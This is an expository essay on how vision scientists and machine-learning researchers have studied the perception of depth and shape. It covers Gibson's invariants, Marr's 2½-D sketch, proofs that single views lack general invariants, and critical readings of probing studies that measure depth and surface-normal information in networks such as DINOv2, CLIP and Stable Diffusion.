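Warren's best example of an invariant comes from the African fish *Gnathonemus petersii*, which produces a weak electric field and senses objects by how they distort it. Each object casts an electric "shadow" on the fish's skin. The shadow's width depends on the object's size and distance, and its peak depends on size, distance and material. But for most objects, the shadow's steepest slope divided by its peak depends only on distance. When researchers trained these fish to swim towards the nearer of two objects, this ratio closely predicted their choices, including their mistakes. A metal sphere 3 centimetres away has the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 centimetres, and the fish misjudged spheres by the expected 1.5 centimetres. Perfect metal spheres are rare in the rivers where the fish live, so the ratio is reliable there.

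From such cases, Warren reconstructs Gibson's general hypothesis that some variable in the stimulation, however complex, specifies each property an animal can perceive. Critics have objected that this hypothesis has little content unless there are limits on what counts as an invariant. Warren also mentions a student project in which Michael Kalish trained a small neural network to catch a ball. The network needed fewer rounds of training once the correlation between its visual input and the ball's arrival point exceeded 0.90, and far fewer above 0.95. Warren concludes that networks can quickly find a variable that specifies what the task requires. However, he gives few details, and most learning methods work faster with less noisy input.

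### Marr's objection and the 2½-D sketch

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) thought Gibson had asked exactly the right question, which was how people get constant perceptions from constantly changing sensations. But he found the answer badly incomplete. Gibson had written that the light contains invariant relations by which an object's rigidity "is specified". Marr replied, "Yes, to be sure, but how?" Detecting an invariant takes a calculation, and he believed Gibson had vastly underrated its difficulty. To use the ratio of 2 in the example of the trees, a visual system has to find the same tree in successive images and separate the effect of walking from that of moving the eyes.

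Marr had seen computer vision researchers make a similar mistake. In the 1960s, almost nobody expected finding the edges of objects in an image to be hard. Researchers then found that some important edges produced no usable change in brightness, while textures and uneven lighting produced many changes that had nothing to do with edges.

Marr thought a completely invariant description of shape was desirable but almost certainly impossible for vision to produce in one step, so he proposed a sequence of representations. The primal sketch describes the changes of brightness in the image and how they are arranged. From this, the visual system computes the 2½-D sketch, which contains the orientation and rough distance of each visible surface, along with the places where either changes abruptly. All of this is viewer-centred and leaves out hidden surfaces. Only the final stage, the 3-D model, is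 object-centred.

Marr had already outlined these stages in *Representing Visual Information* (1977), where he stressed that a representation makes certain information explicit. Researchers who train probes to predict depth and surface normals are looking for something close to a 2½-D sketch.

Marr put shape at the centre of vision partly because of a 1973 lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington. She described patients with damage to the right parietal lobe who recognised a water pail from the side but, when they saw it from above, denied that it could be a pail. Many patients with damage on the left could not name an object or say what it was for, yet they could convey that they had perceived its shape, even from an unusual angle. Marr concluded that vision can work out an object's shape without recognising the object. This evidence comes from people, though, and a network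 trained to name objects may not separate the two tasks.

Marr accepted that some animals manage without such a sketch. A housefly lands when its view expands fast enough, and it chases other flies using only the angle and angular speed of a small patch in its visual field. It probably has no representation of surfaces. This supports Gibson's view that useful behaviour doesn't require a map of depth. But the fly's chase is tuned to fly-sized targets a few inches away, so it also wastes energy chasing falling leaves and, in Marr's example, distant elephants.

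In *Against Direct Perception*, Ullman (1980) criticised Gibson's further claim that perception is direct, meaning that no internal representations or computations come between the light and what a person perceives. Ullman defended the view, by then central to cognitive science, that mental processes are computations on internal representations. He agreed that processing does not create the information, but argued that processing must extract it and make it explicit.

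The two sides have more in common than this dispute suggests. Warren (2012), in *Does this computational theory solve the right problem?*, pointed out that Marr had borrowed much of his approach from Gibson, including the idea of starting with the goal of vision and the available information.

Direct perception also need not be simple, because Gibson's hypothesis, as Warren reconstructs it, allows the variable that specifies a property to be very complex. Gibson's denial of internal representations is harder to defend. *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world* points out that animals retrieve objects that are out of view, which seems to require some kind of representation. Nobody doubts that artificial networks compute their features, but how much information about shape the images contain is an open question, which mathematics can partly answer.

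### The cross-ratio

Some measurements really are the same from every viewpoint. Mark four points A, B, C and D along a horizontal line on a wall, at 0, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Their cross-ratio is

(AC · BD) / (BC · AD) = (2 · 3) / (1 · 4) = 1.5,

where AC is the distance from A to C, and so on.

If the wall faces the camera squarely from 1 metre away, the image positions are also 0, 1, 2 and 4, in suitable units. Now turn the wall so that it recedes at 45 degrees, with A still 1 metre from the camera. A mark at position x along the camera's horizontal axis then has depth x + 1 and appears at x/(x + 1) in the image. (Turning the wall also brings the marks closer together along this axis, but if the spacing on the wall is √2 times as large, they are at 0, 1, 2 and 4 again, and the cross-ratio on the wall is unchanged.) The image positions are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, which give

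(2/3 · 3/10) / (1/6 · 4/5) = (1/5) / (2/15) = 1.5.

This is not a coincidence. Under this projection, the distance between two points x and y becomes

|x − y| / ((x + 1)(y + 1)).

Each of the four points contributes its factor once above the line and once below it, so all the factors cancel.

The cross-ratio fits Gibson's search for invariants among ratios and proportions, and it can be computed even from a single picture. A network that computed it could recognise this pattern of marks on any wall. But the value is 1.5 whether the wall faces the camera or recedes, so the cross-ratio identifies the pattern and contains no information about the wall's slant.

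Other measurements of the same picture do depend on slant. AB divided by BC is 1 on the wall but (1/2)/(1/6) = 3 in the picture of the receding wall. For a wall that recedes with slope a from the same starting distance, this ratio is 2a + 1. If a network has learned that such marks are evenly spaced, it could work out that a = 1 from this ratio, but not from the cross-ratio, which is the same for every slant.

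### A proof for arbitrary objects

The four marks lie on a line, but for arbitrary objects no measurement like the cross-ratio exists, at least for a single view. The proof is simplest for an object made of labelled points in space, all visible from every direction. The labels identify each point in the picture, which should make recognition easier. The view is orthographic, as if from a very distant camera with a strong zoom lens, so the picture loses the coordinate along the viewing direction and keeps the other two.

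Let F be a measurement on the picture that has the same value for all views of any one object. Take any two objects with the same number of points, and write (x₁, y₁, z₁) for a typical point of one and (x₂, y₂, z₂) for the matching point of the other. Now turn one object into the other by changing one coordinate at a time, for all the points at once:

(x₁, y₁, z₁) → (x₂, y₁, z₁) → (x₂, y₂, z₁) → (x₂, y₂, z₂).

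For example, a point might go from (1, 2, 3) to (5, 2, 3), then to (5, 7, 3) and finally to (5, 7, 9). The first two objects in the chain differ only in x, so they look identical when viewed along the x-axis, with the point at (2, 3) in both pictures. F must have the same value for identical pictures, and it doesn't depend on the viewpoint, so it has the same value for both objects from every direction. The same argument applies to the next pair viewed along the y-axis and the last pair viewed along the z-axis. F therefore has the same value for the first and last objects in the chain. Since these could be any two objects, F cannot distinguish between any objects.

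Several researchers published this result at about the same time. Clemens and Jacobs proved it while studying how fast a computer can use image features to look up stored three-dimensional models. Burns, Weiss and Riseman showed that general invariants do not exist for perspective views either. Moses and Ullman (the same Ullman who criticised Gibson) presented it as a limit on recognition without stored models of particular objects.

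The proof uses only three special viewpoints, but it still applies if F is required to be constant only from almost everywhere else, as long as F changes continuously with the image, as the features of ordinary networks do. A continuous measurement that has one value at all the viewpoints around a special one must have that value there too.

The same chain also limits approximate invariance. Suppose F changes by at most ε between views of any one object. The chain contains four objects, and neighbouring objects share a picture, so F can differ by at most 4ε between the objects at the two ends. Over all possible objects, the largest change in F from changing the viewpoint is therefore at least a quarter of the largest change from changing the object. The average changes, for the objects that a network actually encounters, could be much more favourable.

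The proof supports Marr's suspicion that vision cannot get an invariant description of shape in one step. But it is also a problem for his own scheme, because dividing the calculation into stages does not help by itself. The final 3-D model is still a function of the original picture, so if there is only one picture, some stage has to add assumptions about the objects.

The proof does not affect Gibson's main claim, because it concerns one static view and his invariants extend over time. The original object and its neighbour in the chain look the same when viewed along the x-axis, but an observer who steps to the side can see the difference.

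### Restricted classes and non-accidental properties

The proof also requires F to work for the objects in the middle of the chain. If four points lie on a slanted line and only their x-coordinates change, they generally no longer lie on a line. The chain therefore leaves the class of collinear points, which is why the cross-ratio can exist. Similarly, if a network is trained on photographs of mugs and dogs, the photographs rarely show anything halfway between the two. The network may learn a measurement that distinguishes mugs from dogs at almost any viewpoint, but the measurement could fail for unfamiliar objects.

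Another way around the proof is to use yes-or-no properties that are misleading only from rare viewpoints. A straight edge looks straight from every direction, unless it points at the camera and shrinks to a dot. A wire that curves within a plane also looks straight if the camera lies in that plane, but this is unlikely. A straight line in a picture is therefore good evidence of a straight edge in the scene. Researchers call such properties non-accidental, and other examples include whether two edges are parallel and how edges meet at a corner. Irving Biederman based a theory of recognition on these properties, in which people represent an object as an arrangement of simple parts called geons.

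Biederman and Bar (1999), in *One-shot viewpoint invariance in matching novel objects*, tested whether people rely on non-accidental properties when they see an unfamiliar object from a new angle. They designed 12 two-part objects and made two altered versions of each, one with a non-accidental change, such as a straight part becoming curved, and one with a metric change, such as a part becoming longer relative to its width. They chose these changes from a larger set so that people detected both kinds equally well, on average, when the objects had the same orientation. Participants saw one object for 400 milliseconds, then a patterned image, then a second object for 300 milliseconds, and judged whether the two objects were the same.

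When the second object was rotated, by 57 degrees on average, people still detected non-accidental changes with relatively little difficulty. Their detection of metric changes fell well below chance, so they usually called different objects the same. This is a large advantage for non-accidental properties, but the conditions were favourable. Biederman and Bar chose rotations that kept the same parts identifiable, and at the new orientation the two kinds of change were equally detectable for only six of the 12 objects.

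These results support Gibson's case, because they suggest that even a static picture contains properties people can rely on across viewpoints. But an observer can't tell from an edge's straightness whether it points towards the camera or away. A network could therefore recognise objects well from non-accidental properties without representing depth.

### Assumptions about the world

A single picture can also indicate size or depth if the scene follows known rules. On flat ground, the horizon crosses every standing object at the observer's eye height. If a tree in the picture is twice as tall as the distance from its base to the horizon, the real tree is twice the observer's eye height, however far away it is. Warren argues that recovering the scene from an image may be an ill-posed problem in logic, meaning that it has no unique solution, but is well-posed in an environment where gravity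 keeps objects on the ground.

Many vision scientists would instead call this constraint a prior, meaning an expectation about which scenes are likely. Warren anticipates the objection that his constraints are just priors. In Gibson's account, the constraint is a fact about the environment that the animal doesn't have to know. For a trained network, the difference has little practical importance. A network adapted by training to photographs of objects on the ground may misjudge the size of a balloon in mid-air under either description.

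### The bas-relief ambiguity

Shading provides less information about depth than one might expect. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille showed this in the late 1990s with a result called the bas-relief ambiguity, after the shallow sculptures that look much deeper than they are. Let f(x, y) be the height of a surface towards the camera, again in an orthographic view. They considered every surface of the form

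f̄(x, y) = λf(x, y) + μx + νy,

where λ is a positive number that flattens or stretches the relief, and μ and ν tilt it. For a matte surface under distant lights, each of these surfaces can produce exactly the same picture as the original.

The calculation is short. Write f_x and f_y for the slopes of the surface in the two directions. The vector m = (−f_x, −f_y, 1) is then perpendicular to the surface and points towards the camera. The brightness of a lit point is

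a(m · s)/|m|,

where a is the share of light that the surface reflects, and s = (s₁, s₂, s₃) points towards the light and has a length equal to its strength. For the new surface, the perpendicular vector is

m̄ = (−λf_x − μ, −λf_y − ν, 1).

If the light changes to s̄ = (s₁, s₂, μs₁ + νs₂ + λs₃), then m̄ · s̄ = λ(m · s), because the terms with μ and ν cancel. If the surface is also repainted so that ā = a|m̄|/(λ|m|), every point keeps its original brightness. Belhumeur and colleagues proved that the shadows match as well.

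For example, a flat sheet that faces the camera and reflects half the light has a brightness of 0.5 when a lamp of strength 1 is directly behind the camera. Setting λ = 1, μ = 1 and ν = 0 tilts the sheet by 45 degrees and leaves the lamp where it was. The tilt reduces the brightness by a factor of √2, so the new paint must reflect 0.5 × √2, or about 71%, of the light to keep the brightness at 0.5.

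No feature can distinguish the two sheets from shading alone, however large the network is. If a network predicts depth accurately from single photographs, it must also be using regularities in its training images, such as typical object colours and lighting directions. This supports Marr and Ullman's view that vision needs assumptions as well as an image. It also gives some support to Gibson's complaint that a static view is a poor starting point for a theory of perception.

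But the ambiguity does not remove all information about shape. The transformation multiplies all the second derivatives of f by λ, so it preserves whether the surface is a dome or a saddle. A feature could therefore encode that distinction without encoding how deep the relief is or how the surface tilts.

### Several views

Several views can reveal the shape of an arbitrary rigid object. Ullman's 1979 structure-from-motion theorem states that three different orthographic views of four points on a rigid object, not all in one plane, determine the points' relative positions and how the object turned, except that a mirror image in depth always fits as well.

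The calculation is easier in the special case of an object that turns about a vertical axis. Measure all positions from one of the object's own points, so that sideways movements cancel. If another point has horizontal position x and depth z, its horizontal position after a turn by the angle θ is

x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ.

Two views are not enough, because for almost any θ one can choose the depth z = (x′ − x cos θ)/sin θ, and the result fits both pictures. In a third view, after a total turn of θ₂, the position is

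x″ = x cos θ₂ + z sin θ₂ = αx + βx′,

where α and β are the same for every point on the object. Two points are usually enough to find α and β. Comparing the terms in x and z gives cos θ₂ = α + β cos θ and sin θ₂ = β sin θ. The squares of these must add up to 1, so

cos θ = (1 − α² − β²) / (2αβ).

Suppose one point appears at 1, 0.5 and −0.5 in the three views, and another at 0, 0.87 and 0.87. The second point gives β = 1, and the first then gives α = −1. So cos θ = 0.5, and the object turned by 60 degrees between the first two views. The two points have depths of 0 and 1. The mirror image, with depths of 0 and −1 and a turn of 60 degrees the other way, also fits.

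Any further point on the object must satisfy x″ = αx + βx′ with the same α and β. If a point does not, the object has changed shape or turned about a different axis. The changing image therefore contains a relation that depends on rigidity, much as Gibson claimed, but finding it requires matching points across views and solving equations, as Marr and Ullman insisted.

The theorem also assumes that the object is rigid. The psychologist James Todd points out that infinitely many changes in three-dimensional space can produce any given moving image. For instance, points could slide towards or away from the camera as the object turns without affecting an orthographic picture. Inferring shape from motion therefore still requires assumptions, but rigidity is a less demanding assumption than one about typical colours or lighting.

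*A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* makes a stronger claim for Gibson, arguing that vision is fully constrained if one starts from the light at all possible viewpoints instead of a single image. But an actual observer samples only some of these viewpoints, and the paper's computations separate and track objects but don't measure depth.

How far the object turns matters too. For a very small θ, the position in the second view is approximately x + zθ, so depth and angle affect the picture only through their product. An object twice as deep that turns half as far looks almost the same. Belhumeur and colleagues proved that small movements of the object or the viewer leave the flattening λ undetermined. An observer who knows the angle independently, perhaps from sensing their own movement, can calculate the depth from just two views. Networks trained on several views of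 a scene can learn to use the differences between them, but a network that receives one photograph at a time has to infer depth from cues within it.

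## Reading depth and surface orientation from frozen features

In 2024, El Banani and colleagues tested whether networks trained on labels or captions represent depth and surface orientation, even though such training does not require them to estimate depth from a photograph. They ran the same probes on the frozen features of 26 trained networks, and later studies have reused their method.

Earlier, in *What Does Stable Diffusion Know about the 3D Scene?*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on a simpler task, answering yes-or-no questions about regions of an image, such as whether one region supports another. A probe can sometimes answer these from knowledge of objects alone. For example, if the features identify a table and a cup, one can safely guess that the table supports the cup. El Banani and colleagues therefore had their probes predict a value for every pixel, which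 is harder to guess from knowledge of objects.

### How the probes work

The probe is a small convolutional network. For a 12-layer vision transformer, it takes the patch features after layers 6, 9 and 12 and combines them into a map of the whole image. To predict depth in a room, it divides the range from 0 to 10 metres into 256 equal bins and gives each bin a probability. The predicted depth is the weighted sum

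d = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of bin i and cᵢ is the depth at its centre. If the probe is undecided between 2 and 3 metres, it therefore predicts 2.5.

Training reduces two kinds of error. For the main one, let g be the logarithm of the predicted depth minus the logarithm of the true depth at a pixel. The error depends on

mean(g²) − λ · mean(g)²,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the prediction is twice the true depth everywhere, g equals log 2 at every pixel and the expression is only (1 − λ)(log 2)². Mistakes about the overall scale of a scene therefore cost less than mistakes about which parts are nearer. The other error compares how depth changes from one pixel to the next, which encourages sharp edges.

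The main score is the share of pixels where the predicted and true depths differ by a factor of less than 1.25. For a wall 2 metres away, any prediction between 1.6 and 2.5 metres counts as correct.

For surface normals, the same probe outputs a direction and an uncertainty estimate, which reduces the penalty for errors in ambiguous places. The score is the share of pixels where the angle between the predicted and true normals is below a threshold. The strictest threshold is 11.25 degrees.

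The depth and surface-normal scores can disagree. Suppose a flat wall faces the camera from 3 metres away, and the predicted depth rises by 10 centimetres over a 20-centimetre stretch of it. The depth is wrong by only about 3%, but the predicted surface tilts by 27 degrees. The normal score therefore reveals errors in fine detail that barely affect the depth score.

El Banani and colleagues used two image collections, NYUv2 and NAVI. NYUv2 contains indoor scenes recorded with a depth camera, and they trained depth probes on 24,231 of its images. NAVI contains photographs of 36 objects with accurate three-dimensional models, and they used 34 of these objects. Probes trained to predict an object's distance in metres mostly learned its average distance and missed its shape, so for NAVI the researchers rescaled depth to run from 0 at the nearest visible point of the object to 1 at the farthest.

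This rescaling makes the 25% criterion much stricter near the front of an object. A prediction of 0.04 where the true value is 0.02 counts as wrong, although the error is only 2% of the object's visible depth. Every network scores lower on NAVI than on NYUv2, but that doesn't show that networks represent objects less well than rooms.

### What the probes recovered in 2024

The table gives the main results for seven networks. DeiT III, a vision transformer, was trained to classify images, MAE to fill in the pixels of hidden patches, and MiDaS to predict depth. All scores are percentages of pixels.

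| Network | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Normals, rooms | Normals, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 47.6 |
| DeiT III | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 82.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
| MiDaS | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.6 | 39.9 |
| CLIP, convolutional | 78.1 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 31.3 |
| MAE | 67.9 | 36.3 | 44.6 | 30.3 |
| CLIP, transformer | 52.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 17.0 |

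DINOv2 came first on all four measures. Its depth maps included details such as a cow's ear and the legs of a chair, and its root-mean-square depth error indoors was 33 centimetres, against 95 for the CLIP transformer. El Banani and colleagues call Stable Diffusion a close second, which is fair for surface normals, but DeiT III did better on depth. DeiT III was much worse at normals, so its features may contain a scene's rough layout without the fine detail.

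MiDaS did not score highest, even though it was trained to predict depth. One possible reason is that it learned depth only up to an unknown scale, while the probe for rooms had to predict depth in metres. On objects, where scale doesn't matter, it did almost as well as DeiT III. Whatever the reason, a network can learn a good deal about depth without depth labels.

The CLIP transformer's low scores have no simple explanation. El Banani and colleagues first considered the training data, but a version of CLIP trained on LAION, the collection of image-text pairs used to train Stable Diffusion, did no better. SigLIP, which learns from captions with a different training objective, reached 64% on depth in rooms, still well below DINOv2. Replacing the transformer with a convolutional network helped most, raising CLIP's score on the same data from 52% to 78%. Convolutional networks are not better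 in general, though, since DeiT III's transformer beat a convolutional network trained on the same labels. The CLIP transformer's low scores therefore do not show that learning from captions prevents a network from representing depth.

The networks also differ in training data, computing power and many smaller choices, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one difference. DINOv2 had a particular advantage on indoor scenes because its developers used several benchmark collections, including NYUv2, to select its training images, but it also led on NAVI.

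NAVI has a different weakness because its training and test photographs show the same 34 objects, though in different surroundings. A probe could therefore learn to recognise a toy dinosaur and its pose from the features, then reproduce the dinosaur's shape from the probe's own weights. A network that recognises objects well would do well on such a test even if it did not represent depth. This is much less of a concern for NYUv2, whose images each contain many surfaces in varied arrangements.

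### How far position alone can go

In a photograph of a room, lower pixels usually show nearer surfaces. A probe can use this rule to predict depth even if the features contain nothing about depth.

Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat floor and points horizontally at a wall 4 metres away. Let v be a pixel's distance below the horizon, in units where a point 1 metre in front of the camera and 1 metre below it appears at v = 1. The floor at v has a depth of 1.5/v metres, which is 1.5 metres at v = 1 and 3 metres at v = 0.5. The floor meets the wall at v = 0.375, and every pixel above that has a depth of 4 metres.

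These depths can also serve as the prediction for another room, where the camera is 1.4 metres above the floor and the wall is 3.5 metres away. They are too large by a factor of about 1.07 on the floor and 1.14 on the wall. Every pixel is within 25%, so the prediction gets a perfect score without using the second photograph.

The rule fails on furniture. Suppose a chair is 2 metres from the camera in the second room, and its back reaches 1 metre above the floor. Its feet appear at v = 0.7, where the rule predicts 2.14 metres, which still counts as correct. The top of its back appears at v = 0.2, where the rule predicts 4 metres, twice the true depth. A probe has to use information about the chair to predict that depth correctly.

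El Banani and colleagues suspected that CLIP and MAE encoded little more than rules of this kind, for example that floor pixels are close and point upwards. CLIP's blurry predictions looked plausible for rooms but were clearly wrong for objects, which appear in many more poses. But the study did not measure how well predictions based on position alone would score, so it is unclear how much of CLIP's 52% comes from such rules.

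### Checks that make a probe score informative

The most direct check is a position-only baseline, which predicts the average depth at each position in the training images without using the photograph. Shuffling the labels gives a similar estimate. The experimenter pairs each training photograph with the depth map of a different photograph, trains the probe, and tests it against the correct depth maps. The training photographs no longer provide information about their own depth, but shuffling preserves the average layout of a room, so the probe can do no better than predict that layout. If the experimenter also moves the depth values to random positions, the probe can learn only one average depth for the whole image.

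A network with random weights is a stronger baseline. Even an untrained vision transformer's features contain each patch's location, because of the position vectors, and some information about its colour and brightness. The probe can use these to guess depth. If the probe does much better with the trained network's features, the difference must come from what the network learned.

El Banani and colleagues' tables include none of these baselines, but comparing networks partly serves the same purpose. The same probe gets 52% of pixels right with CLIP and 93% with DINOv2, though both are transformers of similar size that receive position vectors. Position and the probe's own abilities are unlikely to explain that difference, so the case for DINOv2 is much stronger than any claim about what CLIP's score means.

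A further problem is that a probe with high capacity, meaning one that can learn complicated functions, can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (John Hewitt and Percy Liang, 2019) proposed a test for this in language networks. For example, a probe might predict whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or something else. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A high score with low selectivity is weak evidence that the network encodes the property, because the probe could have memorised the real answers too.

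A similar control would address the repeated objects in NAVI. An experimenter could choose half of the 34 objects at random and reverse their depth maps, so that the nearest point is 1 and the farthest is 0. General information about depth would not be enough to predict these labels, because the probe would also need information about which object is in the image. If the probe predicted them almost as well as the real depth maps, its original success would be weak evidence that the network represents depth.

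El Banani and colleagues used a convolutional probe, which can memorise more than a linear one. It also combines neighbouring patches, so the probe itself can help turn local cues into a surface.

### Matching points without training

Consistency across views is the other half of what El Banani and colleagues mean by 3D awareness, and they tested it without training a probe. For a point p in one image, they found the two points in the other image with the most similar features, q₀ and q₁. They then computed

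r = 1 − D(p, q₀)/D(p, q₁),

where D is one minus the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors. If the distances are 0.1 and 0.4, r is 0.75 and the match is clear. If they are 0.10 and 0.11, r is only 0.09, as might happen when a chair has two similar legs. The experimenters kept the 1,000 matches with the highest r and counted how many landed close enough to the correct point.

The next table gives the percentage of correct matches on NAVI objects, grouped by how far the viewpoint rotates between the two images. El Banani and colleagues tested four layers of each network, and the table shows the one with the highest average.

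| Network | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| DeiT III | 91.5 | 62.8 | 34.3 | 22.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| MAE | 76.9 | 43.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| CLIP, transformer | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |

Stable Diffusion matches DINOv2 for small changes of viewpoint but falls to CLIP's level, about 11%, for large ones. That score may be mostly due to chance, since any two points on a small object are fairly close together. DINOv2's score for the largest changes rises from 12% a quarter of the way through the network to 32% at the end, so its features seem to depend less on viewpoint in later layers.

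The results for rooms were worse. On pairs of photographs from ScanNet, a collection of indoor videos, Stable Diffusion matched 66% of points correctly when the viewpoint changed by less than 15 degrees, but only 8% when it changed by more than 60. DINOv2 fell from 47% to 8% in the same layer of the network. MiDaS did best on the largest changes, with 14%.

Some of this decline would happen with any network, because a large rotation hides much of the surface that the first image shows, so the differences between networks are more informative. El Banani and colleagues also found failed matches when an object had only turned within the image plane, which hides nothing and leaves every depth the same. DINOv2's patch features follow image rotations badly, as an earlier section described, so not every failed match is a failure to represent three-dimensional structure.

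When the view of a chair changed a lot, Stable Diffusion's features tended to match one leg with another, or one corner of the seat with another. The features appeared to combine the kind of part with its place in the image, such as "the leg on the right", which is a different leg when the chair is seen from behind. El Banani and colleagues suspect this is related to why systems that build three-dimensional animals from an image generator sometimes give the animal several faces.

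"Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models" concluded that the networks' features are consistent across similar views but not in three dimensions. The test may be too strict to support that conclusion, because it compares whole feature vectors between views. If part of a vector encodes depth, that part changes when the camera moves, and the change could hide a stable description of the surface point in the rest of the vector.

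### DINOv3 and MuM

Later results suggest that MAE's features contain a lot of information about which points correspond, and that comparing the features directly misses most of it. In *MuM*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the frozen features before matching them, so the probe could emphasise the parts that stay stable. They counted a match as correct if it was within 32 pixels of the right place. On ScanNet, the large version of MAE got 72% of matches right and the large version of DINOv2 got 61%. In El Banani and colleagues' test without a probe, the same two networks had scored 16% and 36% for the smallest viewpoint changes. The two tests used different thresholds, so their percentages can't be compared directly, but the order of the two networks reversed.

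Nordström and colleagues also introduced their own network, MuM. It receives between 2 and 24 images of one scene, with three quarters of the patches hidden in each, and learns to fill in the missing pixels. It can use the other views to do so, but it never receives depth labels. An older network, CroCo v2, learned from pairs of images in a similar way. The comparison also included DINOv3, which succeeded DINOv2 and was trained on billions of unlabelled images.

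| Network | Depth error, rooms | Normals within 11.25° | Matches, outdoors | Matches, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.34 m | 60.4% | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| MuM | 0.41 m | 54.3% | 94.2% | 78.9% |
| CroCo v2 | 0.51 m | 50.0% | 75.7% | 66.6% |
| MAE | 0.59 m | 49.1% | 73.4% | 71.6% |

MuM was best at matching, but DINOv3 was clearly better at predicting depth and surface normals from a single image. A network can therefore be better at one part of 3D awareness without being better at the other. This fits the 2024 results, in which networks that did well on one single-image task usually did well on the others, but not always on matching across large changes of viewpoint. Training on multiple views strongly favors features that identify corresponding points, while training on a huge and varied collection of photographs may teach a network more about what surfaces usually look like.

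MuM's advantage at matching may be smaller than it appeared in the outdoor test, because its training images included photographs from MegaDepth, the collection used for that test. On ScanNet, which was not in its training data, MuM beat DINOv3 by less than one percentage point.

The depth errors in this table come from a linear probe. DINOv3's error of 34 centimetres is close to the 31 centimetres that El Banani and colleagues achieved with a convolutional probe on the large DINOv2. The networks and training details differ, but a linear probe evidently recovers much of the depth information that a larger one does, which makes it less likely that the earlier success came mostly from the larger probe.

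The two papers' surface-normal scores are weak evidence that DINOv3 is worse than DINOv2. Large DINOv2 scored 64.1% in the earlier paper and DINOv3 scored 60.4% in the later one, a difference of 3.7 points. But the large MAE scored 45.6% in the earlier paper and 49.1% in the later one, although the later paper says it follows the same protocol. Details of the set-up can therefore change one network's score by 3.5 points, almost as much as the gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3.

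### New views and hidden surfaces

All these depth probes need measured depth for training. *Feat2GS* (2024) replaces the depth labels with the task of reconstructing new views. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs in space and can draw them from any camera position. If blobs derived from a network's features produce a good picture from a new position, the features must have contained useful information about the scene. Scoring the picture requires only ordinary photographs, so the test can use scenes without measured depth.

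But a good picture is less direct evidence of correct depth than a depth map is. If the blobs for a plain white wall are half a metre too far away, the picture may hardly change. Colour errors can also lower the score of features that encode shape well. The approach therefore complements depth probes, which measure the surface itself.

A depth map describes only the first surface along each line of sight. In *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations*, Akola and Fouhey (2026) asked whether multi-view networks also represent the surfaces hidden behind the first. They trained a probe to predict up to four depths per pixel, one for each surface along the line of sight, including hidden ones. For a pixel on the front of a sofa, these surfaces might be the sofa's front, its back, and then the wall.

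The experimenters retrained only the last layer of the part of VGGT that outputs depth, so that it output four depths instead of one. They measured the relative error, the absolute difference between the predicted and true depths divided by the true depth, averaged over pixels. The error was 0.197 for VGGT and 0.167 for WorldMirror, another multi-view network. A baseline that always predicted the average for the data set had an error of 0.319.

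Akola and Fouhey write that the probes halve the error. This is nearly right for WorldMirror, at 48%, but the reduction for VGGT is 38%. More importantly, the score combines visible and hidden surfaces, and VGGT was already trained to predict the visible surface. Suppose that half the test depths belonged to visible surfaces, that the probe's error on these was 0.05, and that on hidden surfaces it did no better than the baseline's 0.319. The combined error would be about 0.185, slightly lower than VGGT's actual error. The half and the 0.05 are invented, but the example shows that the combined score could improve a lot without any knowledge of hidden surfaces.

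The examples in the paper show plausible structure behind the first surface, so VGGT's features may well contain information about hidden surfaces. A separate score for each surface would help to settle this, as would a better baseline, such as a small network that receives only the visible depth map. A probe can learn that walls continue behind sofas without finding anything about the hidden part of the wall in VGGT's features. The probe is also linear only in a narrow sense, because the layers just below it have already converted the network's features into a form suited to depth prediction.

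### Fine-tuning an image generator

Fine-tuning, unlike probing, continues a network's training on a new task and changes its weights. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to produce depth and normal maps as images. They mixed a small proportion of data from these and other vision tasks into the generator's original training data, and called the resulting model Vision Banana.

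To express depth as colour, they first convert a depth of d metres to a number between 0 and 1:

f(d) = 1 − 1/(1 + d/10)².

A depth of 1 metre becomes 0.17 and a depth of 10 metres becomes 0.75, so nearby surfaces get a large share of the range. Each number then corresponds to one colour on a fixed path from black to white through the bright colours. No two depths share a colour, so a program can convert the picture back to metres. Surface normals are simpler because their three components can directly set the amounts of red, green and blue.

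Vision Banana predicted depth to within 25% of the true value for 88% of pixels, averaged over six test collections. On the four that also had results for Depth Anything 3, a specialised depth network, it scored 92.9% against 91.8%. On nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, it scored only 64%, against 84% for another specialised network. For surface normals, it had the lowest average error on indoor scenes. All its depth training examples came from computer-generated scenes, and none came from the test collections.

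On NYUv2, Vision Banana got 94.8% of pixels right, the same as El Banani and colleagues' probe on the large DINOv2. But the probe was trained on thousands of NYUv2 images, so it could adapt to that dataset's rooms and camera. Vision Banana had no such training, which makes its result more impressive as depth prediction. Its result is harder to interpret as evidence about what the original network represented.

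Gabeur and colleagues argue that the generator must already have had the necessary representations, because a little extra training brought them out. They also point out that Vision Banana remained about as good as the original generator at making pictures. People preferred its images in 53.5% of comparisons for text-to-image generation and 47.8% for image editing. Other researchers had already prompted image and video generators, without fine-tuning, to draw pictures that resemble depth maps, but not in a format precise enough to score.

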